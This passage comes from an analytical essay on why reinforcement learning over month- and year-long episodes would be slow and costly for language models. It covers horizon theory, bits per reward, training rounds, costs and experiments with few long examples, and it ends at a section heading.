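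These theorems are compatible with the straight line in the digit experiment, partly because the theorems count episodes while Hilton and colleagues counted steps. Dividing their a + b·h steps into episodes of h steps gives a/h + b episodes, which approaches a constant as h grows. The conversion is rough, because the digit task has no episodes, but the result resembles the 2021 theorem. Li and colleagues also note that any algorithm needs a number of steps at least proportional to H, so the total number of steps still rises with the horizon in both cases.

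The limit on total reward also means that each mistake matters less in a long episode. If a year consists of 10,000 equally important decisions and the target is to come within 1% of the best possible result, the learner can get 100 of them wrong. The problem is harder than the theorems describe if a developer needs every decision to be right, perhaps because a single bad contract could bankrupt the company.

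The most restrictive condition is that the number of states stays fixed while H grows. The learner then returns to the same few states many times in a long episode, so one episode provides a great deal of practice. In the example with 101 unrelated choices, each choice comes up only once per episode and a longer episode adds new ones, so the number of states grows with the number of steps, and the theorems allow the number of episodes to grow as well. A state must also contain everything that affects later rewards. If a supplier contract from week one causes a loss in month eleven, every state in between has to include that contract. Nobody could list all such states for a company, and the company would rarely return to exactly the same one.

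The early algorithms are also impractical to run. The list of policies in the 2020 proof is too long for any computer to work through, even for small problems. Developers of language models instead use policy gradients, which discard most of the information about which states led where. Still, the theory suggests that part of the difficulty of learning over a long horizon comes from the learning method and not from the delay itself. Better methods might reduce that difficulty. One long-standing attempt is value bootstrapping, in which a model learns partly from its own later predictions. But the theorems do not yet provide a method that would work for a language model running a company.

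### How much information one result carries

Besides being hard to attribute, a single result carries little information. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, learning whether it passed or failed provides on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is largest at a success rate of 50% and falls when the result becomes more predictable.

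| Success rate | Bits per result | Results needed for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 88 |

A success rate of 99% also provides only 0.08 bits, because the formula is symmetric. The formula doesn't depend on the length of the episode, so a pass or fail provides at most one bit whether the attempt took ten tokens or ten million.

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compared how much a language model can learn per token in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. It can learn at most roughly 16 bits from each one at the start, because that is the information needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000. Later in training the model can already predict much of the text, and Ord estimated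 that about 3 bits per token remain to be learned. In reinforcement learning, the reasoning models of the time generated more than 10,000 tokens before receiving a single pass or fail, which carries at most one bit, or less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guessed that models generated a million tokens per attempt on the longest software tasks they could then complete about half the time.

On these figures, reinforcement learning provides between a thousandth and a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining, and the gap widens as tasks get longer. Steve Newman, whom Ord quotes, pointed out that a model practising on month-long projects would learn only one bit a month. That rate applies to one project at a time, and a developer that runs a thousand in parallel gets up to a thousand bits a month.

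Ord called these figures upper limits on what a model can learn, so it may learn less. He also pointed out that feedback can carry more information than pass or fail. A partial-credit score stored as a 32-bit number could in principle carry up to 32 bits, although he doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. For the company assistant, full annual accounts contain much more information than "good year" or "bad year", since they show which product lines lost money. But somebody still has to work out which of the assistant's actions caused each loss.

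### Why so few bits can be enough

Ord's figures are hard to reconcile with how well reinforcement learning has worked on language models. One possible explanation is that a model needs surprisingly little information to learn to reason better. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* estimated how much information some typical training runs provided. The AI company's own run used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which provided at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model known for learning to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, trained on 5.3 million episodes, which provided at most 5.3 million bits, less than a digital photograph usually takes up.

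If training adds so little information, a small change to the model should be enough to store it. The company tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, even the smallest standard version, which added about 3 million parameters to a model with 8 billion, matched the results of training the whole model.

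In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on school mathematics problems by adjusting only 13 numbers, which take up 208 bits in total. Each number controls the strength of a fixed pattern of changes across the model. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%, while training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions raised it only to 83%.

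The gain may be less impressive than it looks. The same untrained model scored 88% on the same kind of problem in another of the paper's experiments, so much of the improvement could come from learning to present answers in the expected way. The researchers also mention evidence that this family of models had seen similar problems during pretraining. But presentation alone is harder to credit for the gain on a set of six mathematics tests, where an update of the same size raised the average score from 40% to 50%. Training every parameter raised it to 55%.

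Morris and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's advantage over imitation to how each method separates useful information from noise. A worked solution does not show which of its words mattered, so a model that imitates it has to learn the phrasing along with the reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at the same problem. Features that lead to right answers correlate with the reward, while irrelevant ones average out. The results of k attempts provide up to k bits of information. The same averaging overcomes poor credit assignment, and it works well here because attempts at a mathematics problem take little time and can all start from the same point, whereas a company can't repeat the same year.

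Their experiment also suggests that the limit in bits is not the main obstacle. The 13-parameter model made about 90,000 attempts, according to the paper's description of the training. Those attempts could have provided up to 90,000 bits, while the finished update stored 208. The researchers were not trying to minimize attempts, so a run designed to do that might have needed far fewer. Still, a training run may need many more results after it has received enough bits to describe the change, mainly to average out noise.

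*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay replying to Ord, emphasizes what the bits are about. Pretraining supplies many bits, but most concern the wording of text that has little to do with any particular task. A reward supplies one bit about whether the model succeeded, which is what the developer wants to improve. As evidence, the essay notes that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts usually works worse than reinforcement learning, even though imitation provides feedback on every token.

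The essay accepts that reinforcement learning still receives very little information. Reinforcement learning works on language models because pretraining has already supplied most of the knowledge, so only a small change remains. It could not teach a model language from scratch. Developers therefore often add "mid-training", which is more next-token prediction on text that resembles the target task, so that the model succeeds often enough for rewards to be informative. Hilton and colleagues roughly estimated that their models, trained without pretraining, needed 100 to 1,000 times as much play as a person to learn Dota 2. They expected a smaller gap for pretrained models.

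Ord suspects that a model trained on few bits can become very good at the tasks it practises without improving much elsewhere, whereas pretraining improved thousands of skills that nobody had singled out. The essay also predicts narrow improvements, but attributes the narrowness mainly to the choice of rewards, which cover only some tasks.

How much an assistant learns from feedback that takes a year to arrive therefore depends heavily on what it already knows. If pretraining has taught it several sensible ways to run a company, a modest number of results might be enough to shift it toward the better ones, but a few hundred bits of feedback will not teach it a necessary skill that it lacks.

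Even a few bits of information about an AI assistant's advice may be hard to get from a company's results, because those results depend so much on luck. By contrast, when a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem, the result depends almost entirely on what the model wrote. Suppose that sound advice from the assistant raises the chance of a good year from 50% to 55%, and that half of its advice is sound. Learning whether the year was good then provides a full bit about the company, but only about 0.002 bits about whether the advice was sound. At that rate, it would take more than 500 company-years to learn one bit about the advice.

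## The calendar time and money that long episodes take

A developer can collect 500 company-years of results in one year by running copies of the assistant in 500 companies at once. More copies produce more results, but they don't add rounds of learning. In each round, the developer runs the current model, scores its episodes and updates it, and the next round starts from the updated model. If episodes last a year, 10,000 copies produce 10,000 outcomes a year but only one round of learning. With one-hour episodes, a year has room for up to 8,760 rounds.

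| Length of episode | Most rounds in a year | Outcomes a year from 10,000 copies | Time for 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8,760 | 88 million | 6 weeks |
| 6 hours | 1,460 | 15 million | 8 months |
| 1 week | 52 | 520,000 | 19 years |
| 1 month | 12 | 120,000 | 83 years |
| 1 year | 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 years |

Real training would be slower, because grading and updating also take time. A thousand rounds is a realistic number. *BatchGen* (2026), a paper on running language models efficiently, gives the usual number of attempts per round as 256 to 1,024. At that size, the 5.3 million episodes used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero to reason would have taken roughly 5,000 to 21,000 rounds.

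### Why more copies do not replace more rounds

Extra copies make an update more accurate, because luck averages out over more companies. They do much less to increase how far the developer can safely change the model in one update. The results show which small changes would have improved the model that produced them, so they become a poor guide once the model has changed a lot. Training methods therefore usually limit how much the model changes in each round. *KLong* uses a common formula in which an update gains nothing by raising an action's probability by more than a set fraction of its previous value. Suppose that fraction is 20%, and the assistant offers suppliers a profitable kind of contract 1% of the time. Getting it to do so at least half the time would take about 22 rounds, which would last less than a day with one-hour episodes and 22 years with one-year episodes. A developer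 with 10,000 results could risk larger steps, but the results would still describe only the old model's behaviour.

Each improvement also changes what the model needs to learn next. Once the assistant stops offering deep discounts, the company has customers who pay full price, and the assistant has to learn how to keep them. None of the first year's 10,000 copies had much practice at this, since they were all still offering discounts. The developer could learn more in the first year by having the copies try many different strategies from the start. But it would have to choose those strategies before seeing any results, and it could not refine the best ones until the following year.

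### Results from an outdated model

A developer could avoid waiting a year between updates by starting a new group of companies every week. After the first year, results would arrive weekly and allow 52 updates a year, but each result would come from a model that was 52 updates old.

Developers already face a small version of this problem. Some episodes take much longer than others, and a developer that doesn't want to wait for the slowest ones must update the model while those are still running. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes a rule that discards an episode if a model more than five updates old produced any part of it. If every episode lasted a year, that rule would allow only five updates a year, no matter how many companies took part.

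Experiments support these limits. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that spent ten days reproducing a published result about outdated episodes. In both the original work and the reproduction, training collapsed when the episodes were too old, but a correction kept it stable. Such corrections give an old action more or less weight depending on how likely the current model is to take it, but they can't provide results for actions the old model never tried.

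Developers can also save part of a long episode. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that excludes only the outdated parts and learns from the rest. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes a system in which a long task can continue through several updates, so a later version of the model finishes what an earlier one began. If the company assistant worked this way, the version that closed the accounts in December would not be the one that had negotiated the supplier contract in January. Many versions would have contributed to the year's profit, which would make credit assignment even harder.

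Some training methods, such as evolution strategies, may be less sensitive to old results. Evolution strategies score many slightly altered copies of a model and move its parameters towards the alterations that did well. *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks* (2026) claims that they lose little when run asynchronously, although its algorithm still limits how old a score may be. This is encouraging for episodes of very unequal length, but it is weak evidence about results that arrive after a year of updates.

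A year is also long enough for the developer to replace the model. If effective computation grows about tenfold a year, as Astral Codex Ten estimated, the developer could train a much more capable successor before the first company's accounts were ready. The successor might still learn from the results, but they would show how its predecessor had performed.

*Solar Open 2* also warns that short episodes finish first, so a developer that updates as soon as some results arrive starts with a skewed sample. With companies, the skew could be severe, because results from those that went bankrupt in the second month would arrive first. The assistant might learn to avoid any risk before a single successful year had ended.

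### What developers can and cannot speed up

The length of an episode depends on how long the model takes to think and act and how long the world takes to respond. Faster chips and better software reduce only the model's share. If the model spends 300 hours computing during a year-long episode, eliminating that time would shorten the episode by about 3%.

Cotra expected long-horizon training to need thousands of forward passes per second, each producing one token or action. She thought a model working at human speed would need between 0.1 and 10 per second. In one of her examples, a model spends a few subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel, which might take a few hours of real time, and a person then judges the result.

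Three subjective years in three hours is 8,760 times human speed. At that rate, a ten-minute phone call to a customer would take two months of the model's subjective time, which is why Cotra's plan could involve people so little. Her examples avoid this problem because a model can work on a theorem or a novel without waiting for anyone, whereas a company assistant needs replies from customers and suppliers all year.

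Developers can also speed up a simulated world, as CEO-BENCH does, but they can't make real customers decide sooner whether to renew a one-year contract. A lawsuit may wait months for a hearing. Orchards and company reputations grow slowly, and a medical experiment that measures survival after five years takes five years. Money sometimes helps, for example by paying for several experiments to run in parallel, but each experiment still takes just as long.

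Waiting adds to calendar time even in work done entirely on computers. *KLong* trained an agent to reproduce published AI research. The paper's plot of one such task shows the agent acting often while it reads and writes code, then less often while it waits for its experiments to finish. A model that generated its output twice as fast would have saved little of that waiting time.

The lease decision is the extreme case, because the assistant acts for a minute and the developer then waits the rest of the year for the result. The developer can use the hardware for something else in the meantime and can collect thousands of lease decisions at once. These decisions would be cheap to collect but would still provide only one round of learning a year.

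### How long training episodes are now

Training episodes in published work last from seconds to hours. In one database task that *TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses to test its training system, 99% of episodes finished within 36 seconds on the faster hardware and the slowest took 157 seconds. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) counts episodes that take minutes and involve hundreds of tool calls among the most expensive to train on. Coding episodes can be longer. *Li²SAO* (2026) limits its coding episodes to 300 turns and one hour, and *SPROUT* (2026) describes attempts in which an agent does hours of correct work before submitting a faulty fix.

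*KLong* used longer cut-offs of two, four and then six hours, the last of which is about half the length of a complete task. None of these sources describes a training episode that lasts a whole day.

Leading companies publish much less about their training. According to the same survey, OpenAI has not disclosed how it trains its coding agent, Codex. People online have quoted a claim that reinforcement learning currently runs "over a week at most". That wording comes from 80,000 Hours podcast host Wiblin's summary of his 2026 interview with Rohin Shah, the head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind.

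Shah was less definite than the summary. In the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, he predicts that developers won't train on year-long episodes, but says that "maybe" they will train on episodes of "a week or a month at most". He was discussing what goals AI systems might learn, and had stressed that he was not speaking for Google. The summary presents his guess about the future as current practice, so it is poor evidence that anyone already trains on week-long episodes.

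Statements from other companies don't establish how long training episodes are either. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks and says such models may act for days or weeks in use, but it doesn't give the length of the model's training episodes. A model can run for a long time in use without training on equally long episodes, as *KLong* shows on a smaller scale. Companies may be training on longer episodes than they have disclosed, but there is no public evidence that they train on episodes of months or years.

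### Hardware that waits for the slowest episodes

Even at these lengths, waiting wastes a good deal of hardware time. Developers train on groups of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run the model and compute its updates. In the simplest arrangement, every GPU must finish its episodes before the update can begin, so those that finish early sit idle. Jacob and colleagues measured the loss on two tasks and several kinds of hardware, and found that between 13% and 30% of GPU time was idle. Some of the GPUs still working were also inefficient, because they run best when they generate many episodes at once and only a few were left. Together, the two losses came to between 17% and 40%.

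Other measurements also show how much time a few slow episodes can take. In tests of *BatchGen*, the last few episodes took between 30% and 80% of the time spent generating episodes. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation time, though this is the longest wait of any GPU, not the average. Adding hardware helps only to a limited extent. *PEARL* (2026) reports a coding experiment in which generating episodes took 81.8% of the running time, even though generation had four times as many GPUs as the updates. A few long episodes can still leave the additional machines idle, as *WAR* (2026) points out.

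Jacob and colleagues recovered some of the lost time without using outdated results. Their system starts computing the update from finished episodes while others are still running, but changes the model only when every episode is complete. This made training up to 1.36 times as fast. The method works when the slowest episode lasts a few minutes longer than the rest, but if it lasted a year longer, the system would have little left to compute while it waited.

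OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* lists a price of $100 for each hour that the core training loop runs on o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. At that price, keeping the hardware waiting through one year-long round would cost roughly $876,000. In practice, a developer would release the hardware and resume training when the results came in.

### The price of tasks and grading

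Developers also have to build or buy the tasks. Barber and Denain obtained prices from people at companies that sell or use training environments. A single task usually costs $200 to $2,000, though an especially complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Sellers charge four to five times as much for exclusive rights.

Simulated software costs more than a single task, but it can support hundreds of them. According to the newsletter SemiAnalysis, replicas of websites often cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI bought hundreds to develop ChatGPT Agent. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace messaging service, at around $300,000. These prices cover reproducing what happens when someone clicks a button, but not simulating how customers would react to a price rise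 over the following year.

Running a training task repeatedly can cost more than buying it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimated that a typical attempt at an advanced task used about 100,000 tokens, or $1.50 at its assumed price of $15 per million tokens. Mechanize expected attempts to become about five times as long within a year. Barber and Denain cite its estimate of about $2,400 in computation per task, enough for 320 attempts at that greater length. Mechanize builds training tasks itself, so it has an interest in persuading developers that cheap ones cost more in the end.

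Checking whether a task is useful for training also takes more time and money when the task is long. A model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts get the same score, and *SPROUT* notes that successful attempts become rare as tasks get longer. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A developer can run 64 attempts at a one-hour coding task in parallel and have the results within an hour, but the same check for the company assistant would take 64 companies and a year.

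Grading adds to the cost and can cause delays. When *KLong* imposed a two-hour limit, most episodes ended at the same time, and the model that graded them couldn't keep up. The machines that generated episodes stood idle until the researchers let them start the next round. To save money, the researchers also replaced the official grading model with an open-source one and used scoring guides written by AI. This combination scored more leniently, giving GPT-5 61 instead of 52, but it ranked the three models they compared in the same order. Those models' scores were far apart, so the test doesn't show whether the cheaper grader could reliably pick the better of two similar attempts, which matters more for training.

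Barber and Denain's interviewees gave prices for whole tasks but not for expert grading alone. An automatic grader comes with the task and can score every attempt, but a human expert has to be paid each time. Suppose an accountant charges $100 an hour and needs 20 hours to review a company's year. Reviewing 10,000 companies that used the assistant would cost $20 million, and reviewing 10,000 that didn't, for comparison, would cost another $20 million. Running the assistant might add $15 million, if each copy generated 100 million tokens at Mechanize's assumed price. These figures leave out the cost of rereading old records and any losses to the companies from bad advice, which could be much larger.

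A leading developer could afford a bill of $55 million. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computation for research and development in 2026. But the $55 million would pay for only one round of learning, and spending more would not make the next round come any sooner.

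## Whether a small share of month-long and year-long episodes is enough

Because year-long episodes are slow and expensive, a developer will do most of its training on short ones and add only as many long ones as it needs. It can collect the results of 10,000 companies in a single round, if that many are enough. But if it needs hundreds of millions of company-years, collecting them will still be too slow and expensive, even if most of the training uses short episodes.

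In Cotra's forecast, the effective horizon length, H, of a training run that mixes short and long episodes is roughly the average length of its data points, so a few very long ones can raise H a lot.

### Three models of mixed horizons

Most tasks require skills that work on several timescales. A StarCraft player uses reflexes constantly, tactics several times a game and strategy over the whole game. A language model can learn grammar from neighbouring words, but keeping a character consistent through a novel means connecting passages that are far apart. Cotra expects models to do best at whatever they practise most, so a language model should make more consistency mistakes than grammar mistakes. If a job needs only mediocre long-range skills, or if short-range skills carry over to longer ones, training on short episodes accounts for nearly all of the cost. Otherwise H may be several orders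 of magnitude higher.

She described three views of how the average might work out. The most optimistic is that short-horizon training dominates. On this view, almost all the difficulty lies in learning to predict the next token, which provides feedback on every token. The model can then use the concepts it has learned in many other tasks and needs very little further training to match people at them, so H stays close to the horizon of pretraining.

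On a more pessimistic view, a fixed share of the data, p, has to be long. Cotra gives 1% and 10% as examples, and mainly had in mind the skill of learning something complex and new over months or years. H is then at least p times the length of the long data points. Spreading the data evenly over many lengths doesn't avoid this. If a developer divided its data equally among ten lengths, starting at one second and each ten times the last, the longest would be a billion seconds, or about 32 years. H would be about 3.5 years, and the longest tenth of the data would account for 90% of H.

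The share of long data might also decay with length. In this model, a fraction q of the data has the shortest length, the same fraction of what is left has the next length, and so on. This could describe a curriculum in which skills carry over from each length to the next, but only partly. With the same ten lengths, and the longest taking whatever remains at the end,

H = q × [1 + 10(1 − q) + 10²(1 − q)² + … + 10⁸(1 − q)⁸] + 10⁹(1 − q)⁹

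Cotra worked out H for q = 0.2 and q = 0.8. The other two rows below use the same formula.

| q | Share of data at the longest length | H |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 4.4 years |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 25 days |
| 0.8 | 1 in 2 million | 15 minutes |
| 0.9 | 1 in a billion | 9 seconds |

Each step up makes the data points ten times as long and multiplies their share by roughly 1 − q. When q is below 0.9, the share falls by less than a factor of ten, so each longer length adds more to the average than the one before it. H is therefore so sensitive to q that someone who was sure that the share decays, but could only place q between 0.2 and 0.8, would be uncertain about H by a factor of 150,000.

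Cotra was most sympathetic to the fixed share when she started her investigation but was very uncertain by the end. She thought different intuitions about this question were an important reason the people she had talked to disagreed about when transformative AI would arrive.

### Share of episodes and share of computation

Long episodes can use nearly all of the computation even when they are a small share of the total. The last column of the table shows how many one-year episodes a mix of one-second and one-year episodes would require for a model of the size Cotra considered most likely, counting each episode as one data point.

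| Share of episodes that last a year | Average length (H) | Their share of computation | Number of one-year episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37 days | Over 99.99% | 65 trillion |
| 1% | 3.7 days | Over 99.99% | 6.5 trillion |
| 1 in a million | 33 seconds | 97% | 650 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1.03 seconds | 3% | 650,000 |

Even when only 1% of the episodes are long, the short ones account for about three-millionths of the computation. Mixing still requires only a hundredth of the computation needed to train on one-year episodes alone. If one episode in a million is long, the reduction is far greater, and H falls to 33 seconds, almost exactly the median of Cotra's short range.

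Cotra's central values give about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, so even if only one in a million were a long episode, the developer would need 650 million long episodes. At the earlier illustrative price of $55 million for 10,000 companies, the results would cost about $3.6 trillion. If the share were one in a billion, they would cost about $3.6 billion. A leading developer could conceivably pay that, but it would also have to find 650,000 companies willing to take part.

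Month-long episodes shorten the wait for feedback more than they reduce the number of episodes needed. If one episode in a million lasted a month, H would be under four seconds and the developer could run 12 rounds a year, but it would still need 650 million month-long episodes. Using a smaller model reduces that number more. For a model with a trillion parameters, Cotra's formula gives about 7 trillion data points, so one in a million would be about 7 million episodes.

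The number of company-years needed to make "1% of training" long therefore differs by a factor of about 30 million depending on whether the 1% refers to episodes or computation. The developer needs 6.5 trillion company-years for 1% of episodes but only about 200,000 for 1% of computation, and those 200,000 barely affect H.

The table assumes that a second of a long episode takes as much computation as a second of a short one. Lease decisions take far less, so a developer could add a million of them to the training with negligible extra computation, but it would still need a million owners who were considering a second shop.

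### When the long-horizon part is simple

These numbers grow with the size of the whole model, which may be the wrong basis for them. Most of a model's parameters may serve skills it can learn from quick feedback. If only a few parameters concern what happens over a year, a correspondingly small number of long episodes might be enough to train those few.

Cotra illustrates this with an artificial example. A model controls a body with many joints and has to learn to walk. It receives a reward of 1 for moving left for 10,000 time steps and nothing for anything else. Learning to move at all is very complicated, but the feedback comes quickly. Learning which way to go requires feedback over 10,000 steps, but the answer is only "keep going left". If learning to move takes N data points and learning the direction takes M, the average horizon is

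H = (N × 1 + M × 10⁴) / (N + M)

Suppose N is a billion. If M is 1,000, H is 1.01 steps, and the long part adds about 1% to the cost. If M is 100,000, the two parts cost the same, so H is about 2 steps.

A behaviour can be simple to describe and still be hard to discover. A model that steps left or right at random will practically never go left 10,000 times in a row, so it might train for a very long time without receiving a single reward. Rewards can also depend on luck. The walking model is always rewarded if it takes the right steps, but a good decision doesn't guarantee that a company makes a profit. "Don't teach customers to wait for discounts" fits in one sentence, but if its effect on profits is small, it could take hundreds of company-years to distinguish that effect from chance. M therefore depends on both how much there is to learn and how noisy the results are.

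Cotra was unsure how well the example represents real training. Nobody knows how to measure what fraction of a model's capacity a skill takes up, and she wondered whether the question makes sense. Her best real case was OpenAI's Dota 2 system. A game typically takes about 20 minutes, but the system used a horizon of only about 2 minutes and still became strong enough to defeat people. She attributed this largely to its fast, precise fighting, which made up for mediocre strategy over the whole game. It may have needed relatively few long examples because it never had to learn strategy well.

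That is encouraging, but it covers only a tenfold gap. A year is 52 times as long as a week and nearly 9,000 times as long as an hour. The company assistant may also have less chance to compensate for poor strategy, since prompt and courteous replies to customers will not make up for a ten-year lease on a bad shop.

Cotra found another hint in the human genome, which holds about 750 megabytes. Natural selection worked over whole lifetimes, and everything people inherited from it has to fit in the genome, along with the instructions for the rest of the body. There may therefore be relatively little to learn over horizons of several years. Of two ways to apply this to AI, Cotra found it more plausible to use the genome's size as a bound on how much of an ordinary model's training data has to come from long episodes. She was quite sceptical of the other, that researchers could build a transformative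 model with only about 750 million parameters, because it would require a design very different from current ones.

Treating each byte as a parameter puts the bound into numbers. Training needs 750 million long data points at one per parameter, a ratio Cotra uses in a rough calculation about mice, or about 21 billion under her scaling formula. These are roughly one in 870,000 and one in 30,000 of the data points in her central case. If each long data point lasts five subjective years, the average she assumed here, H comes to between three minutes and an hour and a half. Training would then take far less computation than training on long data alone, but it would still need at least 750 million five-year episodes.

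Her video-game argument, described earlier, made her somewhat sceptical of this bound as well. The bound may be too high, since much of the genome has nothing to do with behaviour. But it also leaves out what people learn during their lives, often from somebody else's mistakes. The genome may help explain why people can learn to run a company, but it contains nothing about leases or discounts. An AI system would have to get that knowledge from text or from its own long episodes.

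### An experiment with a few long examples

Researchers can test directly whether a few long examples are enough, if "long" means many steps. Nobody outside the developer knows what an ordinary language model was trained on, so a model that handles a long task may have seen many similar ones. In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training models from scratch in an invented world.

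The tasks resemble crafting in a video game. The model starts with some materials, a few of them useless, and has to make a target item by combining materials according to recipes it learned in training. It might combine a crystal with a glowing fern to get a solution, then use that solution in another recipe. The researchers created three worlds for these tasks, about alchemy, livestock farming and electronics. They defined a task's length as the smallest number of combinations that produces the target. Short tasks take one to five combinations, middle-length tasks take six to eight, and long tasks take nine or more.

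The models learned by imitating solved examples. Each model trained for 9,000 updates on a different mixture of task lengths. The researchers gave each model 480 new tasks of each length and eight attempts at each task. They counted a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeded.

The model trained only on short examples solved 93.12% of the short tasks, 0.83% of the middle-length ones and none of the long ones. Its training had covered parts of the longer tasks but never a complete one, and it could not put the parts together. Adding 5% of the middle-length examples raised success on middle-length tasks to 51.88%.

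The long tasks needed far more long examples. Adding 5% of them raised success on these tasks to 11.46%. A model trained on all the short and middle-length examples reached 2.71%, which is a fairer baseline than the one Men and colleagues use, the 0.00% of the model trained only on short examples. With half of the long examples, success rose to 78.54%, and using all of them brought no further gain.

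In each case, the 5% is a share of the available examples of that length, not of the whole mixture, so it doesn't correspond to Cotra's p. If anything, the results count against the view that the necessary share decays quickly with length. With 5% of the middle-length examples, the model learned to solve about half of the middle-length tasks, but with 5% of the long examples, it solved well under half of the long tasks. However, the long tasks could be more than twice as long as the middle-length ones, so the jump in length was also bigger.

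The results are less orderly than these figures suggest. Averaged over single attempts, success on middle-length tasks was 45% with 5% of the middle-length examples, only 49% with half of them, and 88% with all of them. Adding 5% of the long examples to the full set of middle-length ones lowered success on those tasks to 42%. It is hard to see why a few long examples would make a model so much worse at slightly shorter tasks, especially as adding half of the long examples did no such harm. The training runs may have varied, with some models learning to chain steps reliably within 9,000 updates and others not. In that case, the jump from 0.83% to 51.88% could easily have been larger or smaller.

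The form of the examples mattered about as much as their length. In a separate comparison, some models learned to write out how each combination would change their materials before acting, while others learned to name the next action directly. Writing out the changes raised average success by about 39 percentage points on middle-length tasks and 46 points on long ones. A developer might need fewer long examples if it first teaches the model a better way to work through tasks.

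Data quality mattered even more. When the training data contained twice as many poor ways of solving a task as good ones, the model could still do some of the short tasks but almost none of the others. Men and colleagues attribute this to accumulating errors, since a bad choice early on makes every later step harder. Records of a year at a real company are full of bad choices, often ones that the people making them did not recognize as bad at the time.

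This is also the main reason the experiment provides little evidence about calendar delay. The researchers knew the rules of their world, so they could produce correct long solutions on demand. A developer that wants to train an assistant on examples of well-run years must first find out which years were well run. The models also imitated complete solutions, so training did not require working out which of many actions had caused a late result.

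### Very small sets of training examples

Developers start from pretrained models, which a few examples can improve substantially. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion parameters, on just 78 demonstrations of software development and research work. Four doctoral students produced the demonstrations with GPT-5, repeating each task until it succeeded. The demonstrations averaged 42,400 tokens, and the longest had 152,000. On AgencyBench, a test of similar work, the model's average score rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Training the same model on 10,000 examples from another collection of coding tasks raised the score only to 47.8%.

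The improvement was much smaller on other benchmarks. The average of their seven scores rose from 42.1% to 45.6% when the model had access to the same command-line tools, and by about one point when it did not. The paper reports a larger gain, from 43.0% to 57.2%, but those averages include three AgencyBench scores, and the trained model's printed scores average 54.0%, not 57.2%.

AgencyBench has only ten tasks, and at least one closely resembles a request that Xiao and colleagues print to show how much a model can learn from a single demonstration. Both ask for a version of the board game Gomoku that starts with the basic rules and ends with an expert computer opponent. If the printed request was among the 78, part of the gain may come from training on a task much like one in the test.

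Even if the whole gain is real, these demonstrations are long only in their number of steps. The students could see whether a program worked as soon as GPT-5 had written it. An equivalent set for the company assistant would be 78 complete records of well-run years, and a developer would have to tell those years apart from lucky ones.

Reinforcement learning can apparently work with even less. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model on a single problem. Its accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems that included this one. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology, and that an artificial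 problem combining several subjects worked better still.

However, training on a single problem still takes many episodes. The model made 1,024 attempts at its problem in each training step, and one of the most successful runs lasted 1,860 steps, or about 1.9 million attempts. The method reduces only the number of problems needed, and problems were never scarce in mathematics. The equivalent for the company assistant would be to run one company through the same year 1.9 million times.

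The problem in that run is to find the speed of the wind from its pressure on a sail, and the model hardly needed to learn how to solve it. Before any training, 58% of its answers were 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place. (The answer key says 12.8, which is slightly wrong.) Much of the improvement came from learning to write answers in a form the automatic checker could read. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the model for any readable answer, right or wrong, its accuracy on the 500 problems still rose to 65.4%, a gain about four-fifths as large as when they rewarded only correct answers to the same problem.

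A larger model from the same family achieved most of the improvement without training. Putting the sail problem and a worked solution in its prompt raised its accuracy from 51.0% to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after reinforcement learning. A prompt changes none of the model's parameters, so the model must already have had the ability. Training the small model on a problem it almost never solved raised its accuracy only to 45.0%. Models from other families also gained less. Training on the sail problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy from 40.8% to 45.8%, but training on 1,209 problems did no better.

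### Whether the ability is already there

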